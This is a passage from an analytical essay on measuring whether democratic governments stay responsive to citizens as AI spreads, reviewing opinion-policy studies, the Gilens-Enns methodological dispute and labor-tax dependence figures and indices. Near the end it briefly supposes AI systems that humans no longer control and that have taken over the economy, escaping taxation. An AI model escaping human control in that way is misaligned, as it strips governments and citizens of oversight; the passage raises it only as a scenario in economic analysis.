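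This is a mild problem for the institutional view, because if electoral systems, federalism and presidential powers make so little difference, it is harder to say which institutions keep governments responsive. But all 31 countries hold competitive elections, so comparing them can't show whether elections themselves have this effect.

### The public's mood and the direction of policy

A third approach tests whether policy as a whole, rather than on single issues, moves left when the public does. The public's general direction is hard to measure because pollsters keep changing their questions. James Stimson solved this by comparing answers to each question only with answers to the same question at other times. If support for more health spending went from 40 to 44 percent between two surveys, it rose by a tenth, and if support for more school spending went from 60 to 63 percent, it rose by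 a twentieth. Stimson averages hundreds of such ratios, giving more weight to questions that move with the rest, to produce a single series he calls policy mood.

In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson compared public mood with the liberalism of decisions by the House, the Senate, the president and the Supreme Court. Policy followed mood in all four, to different degrees and in different ways. Sometimes voters replaced officeholders, and sometimes politicians noticed the change in mood and shifted their positions before an election could remove them.

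Caughey and Warshaw (2016) built a yearly index of how liberal policy was in each US state, using 148 policies from 1936 to 2014. Their statistical model treats each policy a bit like a question on an exam. A law that divides liberal states from conservative ones reveals a lot about where a state stands, and a law that every state has reveals nothing. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2017), they used the index to ask whether a more liberal public in one year predicted more liberal policy later on. It did, especially on social issues, but slowly. A stripped-down equation of this kind is

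$$\text{Policy}_t = \rho\,\text{Policy}_{t-1} + \beta\,\text{Opinion}_{t-1} + \text{other influences}$$

Here $\rho$ is how much of last year's policy carries over, and $\beta$ is the yearly effect of opinion. With illustrative values of $\rho = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a lasting one-point shift to the left in public opinion moves policy left by 0.05 points in the first year, 0.4 points over ten years and 0.64 points over twenty.

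This slowness makes the measure a poor early warning. If $\beta$ fell by half, policy would have moved about 0.05 points after two years instead of 0.1, and ordinary politics could easily hide that difference. After ten years, the gap would be 0.2 points, which someone might notice, but detecting it that late would leave little time to respond to citizens' loss of half their influence.

Caughey and Warshaw also found that most of the policy response to public opinion didn't require a change in the party in power. In *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, Warshaw gave the example of Virginia, where Republicans lost seats in the state legislature in 2017 but kept their majority. They then agreed to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which they had resisted, apparently because they feared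 losing power.

Steven Rogers thinks the threat of being voted out is mostly an illusion for state legislators. About 35 percent of those who ran for reelection between 2001 and 2020 had no opponent, and only 11 percent of voters can name their state representative. If he is right, legislators are responding to a threat that is usually absent, and responsiveness could decline simply because they found this out. In the data, that decline would look the same as one caused by AI.

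Policy indices also place every policy on a left-right scale, which may not capture some of the most important questions about AI. If left-wing and right-wing voters both wanted to keep software from deciding disability claims, and officials of both parties let it do so anyway, an index of liberalism would not change. The issue-by-issue regression would detect the mismatch between opinion and policy, but only if pollsters had asked about the issue.

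Related research looks at whether the public and lawmakers pay attention to the same problems. In *Representation and Agenda Setting* (2004), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner compared the problems that Americans told pollsters were most important with the subjects that Congress worked on in the decades after the Second World War. The match was close for what Congress discussed and looser for the laws it passed. This method is one of the few that could detect the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, because it starts with problems people raise themselves, even if no one has proposed a policy to address them.

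### Which way the link was moving before AI

A change after 2026 means little without knowing what the link was doing before. The record is mixed.

The match between public opinion and national US policy seems to have worsened in the late twentieth century. Alan Monroe's *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998) compared majority opinion on more than 500 issues with what the government did. The two agreed 55 percent of the time, down from 63 percent in his earlier work on 1960 to 1979. He attributed much of the decline to gridlock. Because his measure is a form of congruence, it can't show whether unpopular proposals were becoming more likely to pass relative to popular ones or whether fewer proposals were passing overall.

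In the states, by contrast, Caughey and Warshaw found that responsiveness increased over the eight decades they studied. According to Rogers, their later book, *Dynamic Democracy*, found that state policy matched opinion about 59 percent of the time and that the rate had risen by about 3 points a decade. MIT News reported that responsiveness was stronger outside the South. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, so part of the long-run increase may come from those states becoming democracies.

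More recent comparisons also give weak evidence that policy has moved closer to public opinion. On Hare and Monogan's seven issues, policy moved somewhat closer to majority opinion between 2008 and 2014, while press coverage of immigration and health care was growing, but they had only two points in time. In Matsusaka's data, congruence rose from 64 percent for laws passed between 1998 and 2010 to 69 percent for those passed between 2011 and 2020. The slope also rose slightly, but he couldn't distinguish either change from chance.

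In Europe, Rasmussen and colleagues found signs that the link between opinion and policy weakened between 1998 and 2013. They caution that this might be because the later surveys covered more countries in Central and Eastern Europe.

These trends make any later one harder to interpret. If congruence in the states had been rising by 3 points a decade and then stopped, it would be no lower in 2036 than it is today, but 3 points below its earlier path. Supporters of the fiscal-dependence view could fairly count that as a loss, but they would have trouble proving it. Matsusaka couldn't confirm a 5-point difference even with thousands of votes, which came from only 33 laws.

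Researchers also haven't agreed on what level is worrying. Rogers said that he and others in his field can't name democracy's equivalent of a normal body temperature. He thinks 59 percent is a little low, whereas Caughey and Warshaw find the overall picture reassuring.

### How up to date the numbers are

None of these finished estimates reaches 2024. Caughey and Warshaw's state index, published in 2016, stops in 2014. The European study, published in 2018, uses surveys only up to 2013. Hare and Monogan's data were four years old at publication, and Matsusaka's December 2025 paper covers laws passed up to 2020. These were all research projects with an end date, and nobody is obliged to repeat them.

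The underlying data are more current, at least in the United States. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about spending on health, schools, defense and other areas since 1973. It now runs every two years, and the 2024 results appeared in 2025. The federal government publishes its spending every year. Researchers could therefore estimate the thermostat model for US national spending up to 2024 with a delay of about a year, though the survey provides only half as many readings as the yearly budget. The Cooperative Election Study, the successor to the survey that Hare and Monogan used, polls tens of thousands of Americans in election years and usually releases its data the year after. Mood is also fairly easy to extend, because it can be estimated from whatever questions pollsters still repeat.

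Collecting data on laws is the slowest part of updating the European study. A researcher would have to find survey questions on the right policies, then use government documents, news reports and academic work to establish what the law said in as many as 31 countries on the day of each survey. Student assistants did much of that coding last time. AI could now do a large part of it, which might cut the delay from years to months, if someone checked the coding by hand.

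## Whose preferences governments follow, and why estimates disagree

If AI took over much of the paid work, government policy would probably stop following the preferences of people who earn their living from that work before it stopped following everyone's. A single estimate of responsiveness for the whole public could miss this. Owners of AI companies might gain influence while accountants and drivers lost it, and the average could hold steady because most groups agree on most issues. The test therefore needs to measure responsiveness separately for each group, and political scientists have argued for twenty years about how to do that.

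### The finding that average citizens hardly count

The political scientist Martin Gilens, who later wrote the 2014 study with Benjamin Page, started the debate. He gathered 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked Americans about a specific change in national policy. For each question, he fitted a curve relating income to support and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He then checked whether the change happened within four years.

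Each income group's preferences predicted policy when considered on their own. The slope was 0.31 for the 10th percentile and 0.49 for the 90th, whom Gilens calls the affluent. (These slopes come from a model of odds, so only their relative sizes matter here.) But the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support among the affluent correlated at 0.94 with support at the median and at 0.84 with support among the poor, so a government that followed only the preferences of the affluent would seem to follow everyone's.

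To separate the groups, Gilens kept only the questions on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. That left 723 questions for comparing the poor with the affluent and 322 for comparing the median with the affluent. The slope for the affluent stayed near 0.47 on these questions, while the slopes for the poor and the median fell to about zero. Enns (2026) reran the analysis in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* and got the same numbers, but he disputes what they mean.

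Gilens and Page reached a similar result in 2014 with a different method. They used all 1,779 questions and put average citizens, the affluent and organized interest groups into one model to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. The interest groups were 43 prominent organizations, including unions, the Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Average citizens could still get most of what they wanted without independent influence, if the affluent wanted it too.

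The affluent in these data are not very rich. The 90th percentile of household income was about $155,000 in 2022, and Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn that much between them. Gilens and Page suspected that millionaires and billionaires held much of the influence they had detected, but they couldn't test this with their data. In a survey of wealthy people around Chicago, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, opinions on 66 policy questions correlated at only 0.67 with those of the general public.

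The affluent household in Gilens's data probably lives mainly on wages, as the median household does. People who live on wages and people who live on what they own could come to want very different things from government. Income percentiles don't separate these two groups, which limits what we can learn about AI from these studies.

### When the rich and the middle agree

Much of the criticism starts from how rarely income groups disagree. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a research review by Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), describes a 2017 study in which Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed Gilens's data. Majorities of the affluent and the middle class took opposite sides on only about one proposal in ten. In those cases the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

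Officials who ignored both groups could produce about the same near-even split, because one group or the other wins on every disputed proposal, whatever the government does and for whatever reason. A count of wins measures congruence, and it could stay close to 50–50 while both groups lost their influence.

Enns made a related argument in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). He showed that even where support differs, the middle class and the affluent tend to rank proposals in the same order. Suppose 80 percent of the affluent and 65 percent of the middle class favor one proposal, while 40 percent of the affluent and 25 percent of the middle class favor another. Either group, left in charge, would be more likely to pass the first. Enns found that policy ended up about where it would have if officials had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

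Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that representation of this kind was a counterfeit of democracy. He also calculated that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this calculation used only 5.1 percent of the data, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of all the proposals. That count gives a tax reform the same weight as a minor regulation, so it doesn't show how much those 20 outcomes mattered.

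For a test of disempowerment, Gilens has the stronger argument. If the middle class gets what it wants because affluent people happen to want it too, that will last only while the two groups live similar lives. AI could end the similarity by letting some households live on income from what they own while others lost their wages. The record before 2026 would not show how the middle class would fare then.

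Another criticism is statistical. Support among the middle class and support among the affluent have a correlation of 0.94, so they share about 88 percent of their variation (0.94 squared), and a model containing both has only the remaining 12 percent to separate their influence. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the middle class might be as influential as the affluent without Gilens and Page's model being able to detect it. Gilens replied in 2016 that the critique was misplaced.

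James Stimson pointed out in 2011 that measurement error could also distort these estimates. People with higher incomes tend to know more about politics, so polls probably measure their wishes with less error. When two groups want nearly the same thing, a statistical model attributes most of the influence to the group whose wishes are measured more accurately. A government that followed both equally could then appear to follow only the rich.

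### Why 25 studies disagree

Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates of responsiveness by income group from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2020. In comparisons between rich and poor, policy followed the rich more closely about two-thirds of the time and the poor more closely 12 percent of the time. It followed both about equally in 5 percent of cases, and the rest were unclear. The gap between the rich and the middle class was smaller, but policy still followed the rich more closely in about 60 percent of comparisons.

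In 32 percent of comparisons between rich and poor, policy moved with the rich and against the poor, which was the most common result. This is strange if the two groups mostly agree, because it would mean that support from poor people made a proposal less likely to pass.

One modeling choice accounts for most findings that policy went with the rich and against the poor. The predicted chance of this finding was 8 percent when a study estimated each group's slope in its own model and 59 percent when it put several groups into one model. Of the models that produced this finding, 96 percent included several groups.

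Defenders of the combined model would say that it isolates real influence, while separate models only measure how closely policy happens to match what a group wants. Elkjær and Klitgaard tried to check this by reasoning that poorer people have more real influence in Europe than in the United States, so combining income groups in one model should change the estimates less in Europe. The estimates changed just as much, which they take as a sign that the combined model may handle highly correlated preferences badly. The check is somewhat circular, since it assumes that poorer Europeans have the influence that the studies set out to measure.

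In American studies, both parties usually favored the rich over the poor, Republicans in about eight cases out of ten and Democrats in about two out of three. Neither the subject of the policy nor how specific it was made a significant difference. Elkjær and Klitgaard also describe a study of 21 democracies by Elkjær and Iversen, who found that short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class. Their conclusion therefore depended on which of the two they measured.

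### Simpson's paradox

Enns (2026) argues that the step that had seemed safest, studying only the questions on which groups differ, creates Simpson's paradox. In this paradox, a pattern holds within each part of the data but vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined.

A made-up example with 160 proposals shows how. The poor and the affluent differ a lot on all of them, and each group supports half of the proposals more strongly than the other group does. The first two columns sort the proposals by what most poor people want, and the last two sort the same proposals by what most affluent people want. Each cell gives the number that became law.

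| Proposals | Most poor people against | Most poor people in favor | Most affluent people against | Most affluent people in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent keener | 30 of 60 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Poor keener | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All proposals | 32 of 80 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

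The numbers in the table come from a government that treats poor and affluent people identically, with a majority in either group adding 15 points to a proposal's chances. Yet in each of the first two rows, winning over most poor people adds 20 points, and so does winning over most affluent people. In the bottom row, support from the poor makes no difference and support from the affluent adds 30 points.

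The trouble arises because, in this example, proposals that the affluent are keener on than the poor start 30 points ahead for some reason other than public support. Most of the proposals that poor people favor are ones they are keener on than the affluent, so these start behind, and their popularity only brings them level. For the affluent, the head start and the effect of popularity add up.

Gilens's data have all the features needed to produce this problem. Proposals with more support among the affluent than among the poor were more common than the reverse, and they passed more often at any given level of support. Restricting the analysis to proposals on which the groups differed by at least 10 points made the problem worse, because support in the less favorable group could not exceed 90 percent and support in the more favorable group could not fall below 10 percent.

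Enns tested the argument in three ways. He first simulated 1,000 data sets that resembled Gilens's but gave the poor and the affluent equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 for each group. Gilens's method estimated −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what it had estimated from the real data.

Next he went back to the real data and discarded proposals until both types covered the same range of support in the same proportions. The slope rose from 0.02 to 0.44 for the poor and from −0.01 to 0.66 for the median. For the affluent, it was about 0.3 in both comparisons. Finally, he kept all the proposals with large gaps but added a term to the model for the head start. The slope was then 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

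The result for the median was weaker in that last test. The article's supplement reports a slope of 0.25, which Enns couldn't distinguish from zero. This is the weakest part of his case, because the famous claim was about average citizens.

The paradox also seems to explain odd findings about other groups. Studies that used only the questions in the same data on which men and women differed had found that policy ignored women's preferences or went against them. When the model included the term for the head start, the slope for women became clearly positive.

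#### What the correction can't show

Enns warns against reading this as proof that American policy responds to everyone. In another set of simulations he let only the affluent influence policy, and his corrected method still gave the poor a slope of 0.31. The poor's preferences resemble the affluent's even on questions with large gaps, so the method credits the poor with influence they don't have. The table has a mild form of the same problem, because the rise in each row is 20 points when the true effect of each group's majority is 15.

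So Gilens's method can fail to detect real influence, and the corrected method can produce false positives. Enns concludes that the data can't show whose preferences policy follows, at least for groups defined by income, sex or party.

The paradox doesn't apply directly to the 2014 study, because Gilens and Page used all the questions. Enns instead criticizes how they corrected for errors in the polls. Without a correction, their model estimated a slope of −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent, and Gilens and Page called both figures implausible. The corrected result depends on how strongly the polling errors for the two groups are correlated. Enns argues that Gilens and Page overestimated this correlation, and shows that the result changes a lot when the estimate does.

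He also treats the public as one group and compares its influence with that of interest groups. In this analysis, policy responds to the general public at least as strongly as to business groups. But the public's preferences have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent, so the analysis can't rule out that officials are responding to the affluent rather than to the public as a whole.

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the methodological point but doubted that it changed much about politics. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, he suggested that people had always understood claims that politicians listen to the rich as relative. Enns answered that much of the news coverage had taken the claim of zero influence literally, which implies that voters can do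 nothing. Gelman may be right that the difference between low and zero influence is small for most political arguments, but it matters for a warning system, because influence that is already zero can't fall.

Gelman and Enns also disagreed about what it means if proposals pass more often when the affluent support them more than the poor do. Gelman thought this sounded like the usual view that the affluent have an advantage. Enns gave the example of a 1986 proposal to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Only 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported it. Since 83 percent of the affluent didn't support the cut, a higher chance of passing it would hardly give them what they wanted. Enns suspects that business groups, billionaires or politicians themselves wanted such measures.

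The polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, summarizing a podcast interview with Enns, wrote that the middle class and the affluent "agreed about 94 percent of the time". This misreads the correlation of 0.94 as a rate of agreement. If the affluent were always exactly 20 points less favorable than the middle class, the correlation would be 1, but majorities of the two groups would still disagree whenever middle-class support was between 50 and 70 percent.

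### Countries with less inequality

Elkjær and Klitgaard found that studies outside the United States reported policy going with the rich and against the poor in about seven out of ten comparisons, while American studies reported this in three out of ten. Researchers who copied Gilens's design in Germany and the Netherlands got results much like his, and the pattern in Denmark looks similar. These results count against money in politics as the cause of unequal responsiveness, which should then be weaker in northern Europe, where campaigns cost less, unions are stronger and more people vote.

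Part of the explanation may be that the studies of other countries more often put several income groups into one model. Any that also restricted their data to large gaps could have the problem Enns describes. Elkjær thinks the Danish pattern arises because affluent Danes follow the economy more closely, so their opinions move in step with what governments were about to do anyway.

Whatever the explanation, this weakens the test. Denmark and the United States differ in nearly everything that ought to affect how much influence poorer people have, yet the standard estimates show little difference in that influence or get its direction wrong. They may also miss a change caused by AI.

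### Responsive but biased

The head start in Enns's data appears in the intercept of the line between support and adoption, but most research on unequal influence has looked only at the slope, which is how much adoption rises with support. *Responsiveness gaps* (Persson and Sundell, 2021), a conference draft, examined the intercept in 43 countries, using surveys of more than two million people. It considered the content of each proposal as well as its popularity, classifying economic policies as left or right and cultural policies as liberal or traditional.

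More popular policies were more likely to be in force. But in almost all the countries, governments supplied more of some kinds of policy than the public wanted, and less of others. Suppose that proposals to tax the rich more have 60 percent support on average and governments have adopted 40 percent of them, while liberal cultural proposals have 40 percent support and governments have adopted 60 percent. Adoption could rise with support at the same rate in both sets, but governments would have adopted far fewer of the tax proposals, and far more of the cultural ones, than the public wanted.

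That is roughly the pattern Persson and Sundell found. Policy was more conservative on economics and more liberal on culture than the public wanted, and immigration accounted for most of the cultural gap. Affluent people leaned the same way as policy, but policy went further than even the richest fifth wanted, so unequal responsiveness to voters can't be the whole explanation. Persson and Sundell suggest the political establishment might be the source of the gap. Central banks, courts and international agreements can also push policy in one direction whatever voters think.

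If AI companies gained influence over governments, proposals that helped them might start passing more often at every level of public support, while popular proposals kept their usual advantage over unpopular ones. The slope relating public support to passage would still look normal, so researchers would see the change only if they sorted proposals by whether they helped or restrained AI companies and estimated a separate line for each group.

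### How much influence is left to lose

If Gilens and Page were right, average Americans had almost no independent influence on policy before AI could do much paid work. Government responsiveness to them could then hardly fall further, so we could learn nothing about AI's effect on it from a flat trend after 2026.

Their result would also be a problem for the fiscal-dependence view. The United States needed its middle class for taxes and work throughout the 1980s and 1990s, yet that need would have given those people very little say over policy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that implicit influence doesn't work through opinion. But if that influence protected citizens, AI would weaken something that measures of responsiveness don't capture.

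If Enns's higher estimates are closer to the truth, citizens have more influence to lose and the measure has room to fall. But his estimate of 0.66 for the median citizen has an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 1.06, so even if that influence fell by half, the new estimate of 0.33 would still be within the range.

The choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as any change AI is likely to cause in a decade. On the same set of 322 questions, the slope for the median American is −0.01 by Gilens's method, 0.25 with a term for the head start, and 0.66 after discarding proposals to balance the two types. A researcher who waited until 2035 to choose among these methods could report that citizens had lost their influence, kept it or never had any. Researchers would have to choose the method before seeing the results, including which groups to compare, whether to put them in one model, and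 whether to measure changes in policy or its long-run level.

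## How far governments live on taxes from work

Tax receipts are much easier to measure than political influence. Finance ministries record what they collect, and the OECD has sorted their figures into common categories going back to 1965. Most of the disputes about polls and slopes therefore don't apply to labor-tax dependence, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes and social contributions on work. It is harder to decide which taxes really fall on work, and what it means when a government relies on them less.

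A hypothetical country has a total income of 100. Wages are 60, and a 30 percent tax on them brings in 18. Income from capital is 40, and a 15 percent tax on it brings in 6. Consumption taxes bring in another 8. Total revenue is 32, and labor-tax dependence is 18 out of 32, or 56 percent.

Suppose automation then moves 10 of that income from workers to owners. The wage tax now brings in 15 and the capital tax 7.5, while consumption taxes stay at 8. Total revenue falls to 30.5, and the government's dependence on taxes from work falls to 49 percent.

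A boom can push the share down further. If total income doubles to 200, wages rise to 80, and consumption taxes double to 16, revenue is 58. Dependence falls to 41 percent, even though workers pay a third more tax than at the start.

### About half of all tax revenue

The usual rough measure of how much a government depends on taxes from work is personal income tax plus social security contributions, as a share of total tax revenue. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) has final 2023 figures for all 38 member countries. On average, income tax supplied 23.7 percent of tax revenue and social contributions 25.5 percent, for a total of about 49 percent.

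| Percent of tax revenue, 2023 | Income tax | Social contributions | Labor-tax dependence | Corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 64.8 | 6.0 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 8.6 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 57.4 | 8.4 |
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 11.9 |
| Ireland | 31.1 | 15.6 | 46.7 | 21.5 |
| Norway | 23.0 | 22.2 | 45.2 | 28.8 |
| Chile | 9.3 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 25.3 |
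| Colombia | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |

Among OECD countries, Germany depends most on taxes from work and Colombia least. Denmark pays for its welfare state out of income tax and collects almost no social contributions, so a measure that counted only one of these two taxes would badly misjudge Denmark's dependence.

The long trend is fairly flat. Dividing the OECD's average receipts from the two taxes by its average total gives a dependence of 45 percent in 1965, 53 percent in 1990, 51 percent in 2000 and 50 percent in 2023. The last figure is a point higher than in the table because this method gives more weight to high-tax countries. From 1990, the series also added countries in Eastern Europe and Latin America where income taxes are low.

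The 1965 figure is a reason for caution in treating the share as a measure of how much governments need their workers. The share was lower then, but few people would argue that governments needed their workers less. They raised more of their money from consumption taxes, which supplied 38 percent of revenue in 1965 and 31 percent in 2023.

More recent data show governments relying more on taxes from work. Total taxes in OECD countries averaged 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, the highest on record, according to provisional figures. Income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, which the OECD (2025) attributes to governments raising effective tax rates on labor to meet spending pressures. Its 2026 chapter *Tax revenue context*, which also covers countries outside the OECD, reports that corporate tax fell as a share of GDP in 22 places in 2024 and rose in 17.

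These data are too old to show much about AI. Countries send provisional figures to the OECD about six months after the year ends, and final ones take about a year and a half. On the current schedule, final figures for 2026 will appear in late 2028.

Corporate tax began to supply a larger share of government revenue well before AI could have caused it. The share was 8 to 9 percent of OECD tax revenue from 1965 to 2003 and 11.9 percent in 2023. Across 135 countries and territories, the average rose from 12.3 percent in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OECD Report* (2026). Attributing a further rise to AI would require showing that it exceeded this trend.

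### What the shortcut gets wrong

Personal income tax also falls on dividends, rents, business profits and pensions. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) split the tax by source for 29 countries, mostly using samples of tax returns. Employees' pay was the largest source in every country, but on average the tax on it raised 6.0 percent of GDP, compared with 8.6 percent for personal income tax as a whole. Applying that proportion to the OECD average would lower the estimate of labor-tax dependence from 49 to about 42 percent.

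Denmark's figure changes much more, from 57 percent to 39, when only the part of income tax paid on employees' earnings is counted. That part came to 17.1 percent of GDP in 2023, and total taxes to 44.0 percent. A quarter of Danish income tax falls on pensions and social benefits, so the state is partly taxing money it has just paid out. An aging country could therefore keep a high score while its workforce shrank.

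Income from self-employment mixes pay for work with returns on a business, and owners can often choose how to label it. The share of Dutch income tax that came from employees' pay fell from 64 percent in 2022 to 56 percent in 2023. The OECD attributes this to owners of closely held companies paying themselves profits ahead of a 2024 tax reform. The drop would lower a wage-only measure of the Dutch government's dependence on taxes from work by about two percentage points in a single year, without any automation.

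The mix of income tax was already shifting from employees' pay toward capital before AI. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries, and the share from capital rose in 17 of those. But tax on employees' pay rose as a share of GDP in 18 countries.

The shortcut leaves out some taxes on work. Sweden gets 12.7 percent of its tax revenue from a group of smaller taxes that includes payroll taxes, and counting that whole group as taxes on work would raise Swedish dependence from 48 to 61 percent. Chile requires workers to pay into private funds for their pensions and health care, which the OECD doesn't count as tax. Adding those payments to both taxes on work and total tax revenue would raise Chile's dependence from 15 percent to about 34.

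Workers also pay consumption taxes out of their wages. In the made-up country, after-tax wages are 42 and after-tax capital income is 34. If workers and owners spend the same proportion of their income, workers pay 4.4 of the 8 in consumption taxes. Counting that amount raises the state's dependence on work from 56 to 70 percent before automation, and from 49 to 61 percent afterward. The figures would probably be higher still, because owners tend to save a larger share of their income.

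The shortcut also leaves out money that isn't tax, such as oil income and borrowing. Norway looks close to the average at 45 percent, but the table omits the oil fund, which covers a fifth to a quarter of its budget. If the made-up country kept spending 32 after its wages fell, it would have to borrow 1.5, and taxes on work would cover 47 percent of spending. A government in that position has begun to depend on its lenders, who may care little about how it treats its citizens.

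### The Intelligence Curse Index

Someone has already built a gauge from these figures. Finis Nostri's *Intelligence Curse Index*, a web page that takes up Drago and Laine's idea, scores six countries from 2018 to 2024, among them the United States, Japan, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The formula is

$$\text{index} = \text{corporate tax share} - \text{income tax share} - \text{payroll tax share}$$

A higher score is supposed to mean that a government has moved away from relying on taxes from work. Putting the OECD's 2023 figures into the formula gives −55 for the United States, −37 for the OECD average and −16 for Norway. Colombia, which isn't among the countries named on the page, would get +18, and Chile +10.

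The page describes the index as a baseline in which no sign of AI is expected yet, and notes that tax policy moves the score from year to year. Some of the data are estimates. Japan's figure for 2022 is interpolated from the years on either side, and its payroll figure for 2024 is extrapolated from a trend.

The treatment of Saudi Arabia is a bigger problem. The index was designed around states that live on oil, but it counts only formal taxes, so it leaves out oil royalties and the money that the state oil company, Aramco, pays to the government. Suppose a government gets 75 percent of its revenue from oil, 15 percent from sales taxes, 5 percent from company taxes and 5 percent from payroll taxes. Company and payroll taxes each make up 20 percent of formal taxes, so the index is zero. If oil counted as company tax, the index would be +75.

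The United States is a good check on what moves the index. According to the page, the income tax share fell from 45.3 percent in 2022 to 39.9 percent in 2023, while the corporate share rose from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Those two changes alone would raise the index by 7.2 points. Finis Nostri attributes the fall in income tax to a collapse in capital gains after the stock market dropped in 2022, and part of the rise in corporate tax to a new minimum tax.

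The OECD's totals fit that explanation. US tax revenue fell from 28.0 to 25.6 percent of GDP in the same year. Income tax, calculated from those totals and its share of revenue, fell from about 12.7 to 10.2 percent of GDP, which accounts for the whole drop. All other taxes together held steady, and payroll contributions would have fallen if wages had slumped. So the index moved toward "less dependent on labor" because investors paid less tax on share sales.

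Ireland collected almost €33 billion of its €137 billion in tax revenue from corporate tax in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). That 24 percent share is already above the 21 percent at which a country is closer to Norway than to the OECD average in Drago and Laine's comparison. Income tax and social insurance made up about 40 percent of the total, compared with 47 percent in the OECD's figures for 2023, though the two sources may not count contributions the same way.

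Irish income tax receipts have more than doubled since 2015, and tax receipts from companies, many of them foreign multinationals, have grown even faster. Ireland may be the closest example of a democracy with a large windfall from technology profits, so it would be worth watching. But it can't show what happens when such profits come from replacing workers.

### How far the tax base could shrink

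Economists disagree about whether AI will shrink the tax base enough to matter. The most radical scenario, in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, is transformative AI, meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work. They divide its effect on taxes into two stages.

In Stage 1, labor's part in the economy shrinks, but people still do nearly all the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government could raise from taxes on labor, as a share of output, is

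$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, so $1-\alpha$ is the labor share, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, an illustrative value, the ceiling is 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent and 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent.

Income tax and social contributions now bring in about 17 percent of GDP in the average OECD country. With the same $\varepsilon$, raising that much from labor becomes impossible once the labor share drops below about 19 percent. Governments would hit political limits long before then, because collecting 17 percent of GDP from that base would take a tax rate of about 91 percent.

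Korinek and Lockwood's remedy for Stage 1 is to tax consumption. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages and existing wealth, since people spend both. At a consumption tax of 25 percent, someone with 100 to spend gets goods worth 80, just as if the government had first taken 20. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all its current tax revenue this way.

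It is harder to tell from consumption taxes whether a government depends on its citizens. In the model, the revenue funds an equal payment to everybody. If a citizen without a job lived on a payment of 100 and the tax took back 20, the government would gain nothing from that citizen. The net revenue would come from people who owned capital, so the government would depend on them no matter how many other people paid the tax.

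In Stage 2, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, so taxes on human consumption raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. In a simple version, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future. At the rate Korinek and Lockwood use, around 4 percent, AI capital worth 1,000 would yield 40 a year in tax.

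Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, is less worried about revenue. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most rich countries already have large consumption taxes, and that most governments tax capital whatever the theory recommends. He thinks the harder problems are what displaced workers will do and whether people will regard the system as legitimate. He would rather use the money to subsidize various kinds of work than pay a universal basic income.

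He suggests that taxing the owners of AI may discourage some investment but could also persuade citizens that the system is fair, which might matter much more. On the Intelligence Curse Index, however, the same tax would look like a step toward the curse.

Weinzierl also asks why AI systems that humans no longer control would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's Stage 2 seems to need a government that still has power over AI after AI has taken over the economy. If a government had lost that power, the loss would show up in tax statistics only very late.

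#### The rebuttal

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long argues that displaced workers mostly move into new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology, and that the US labor share has stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent since the 1950s. She wrote the article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favors technology.

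She calculates how far the labor share would have to fall before tax revenue fell too, starting from a labor share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion. Because the economy grows, the share would have to drop to about 52 percent within a year to bring revenue below $4.7 trillion, and keep falling to about 21 percent by the tenth year to hold it there. Historically, the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

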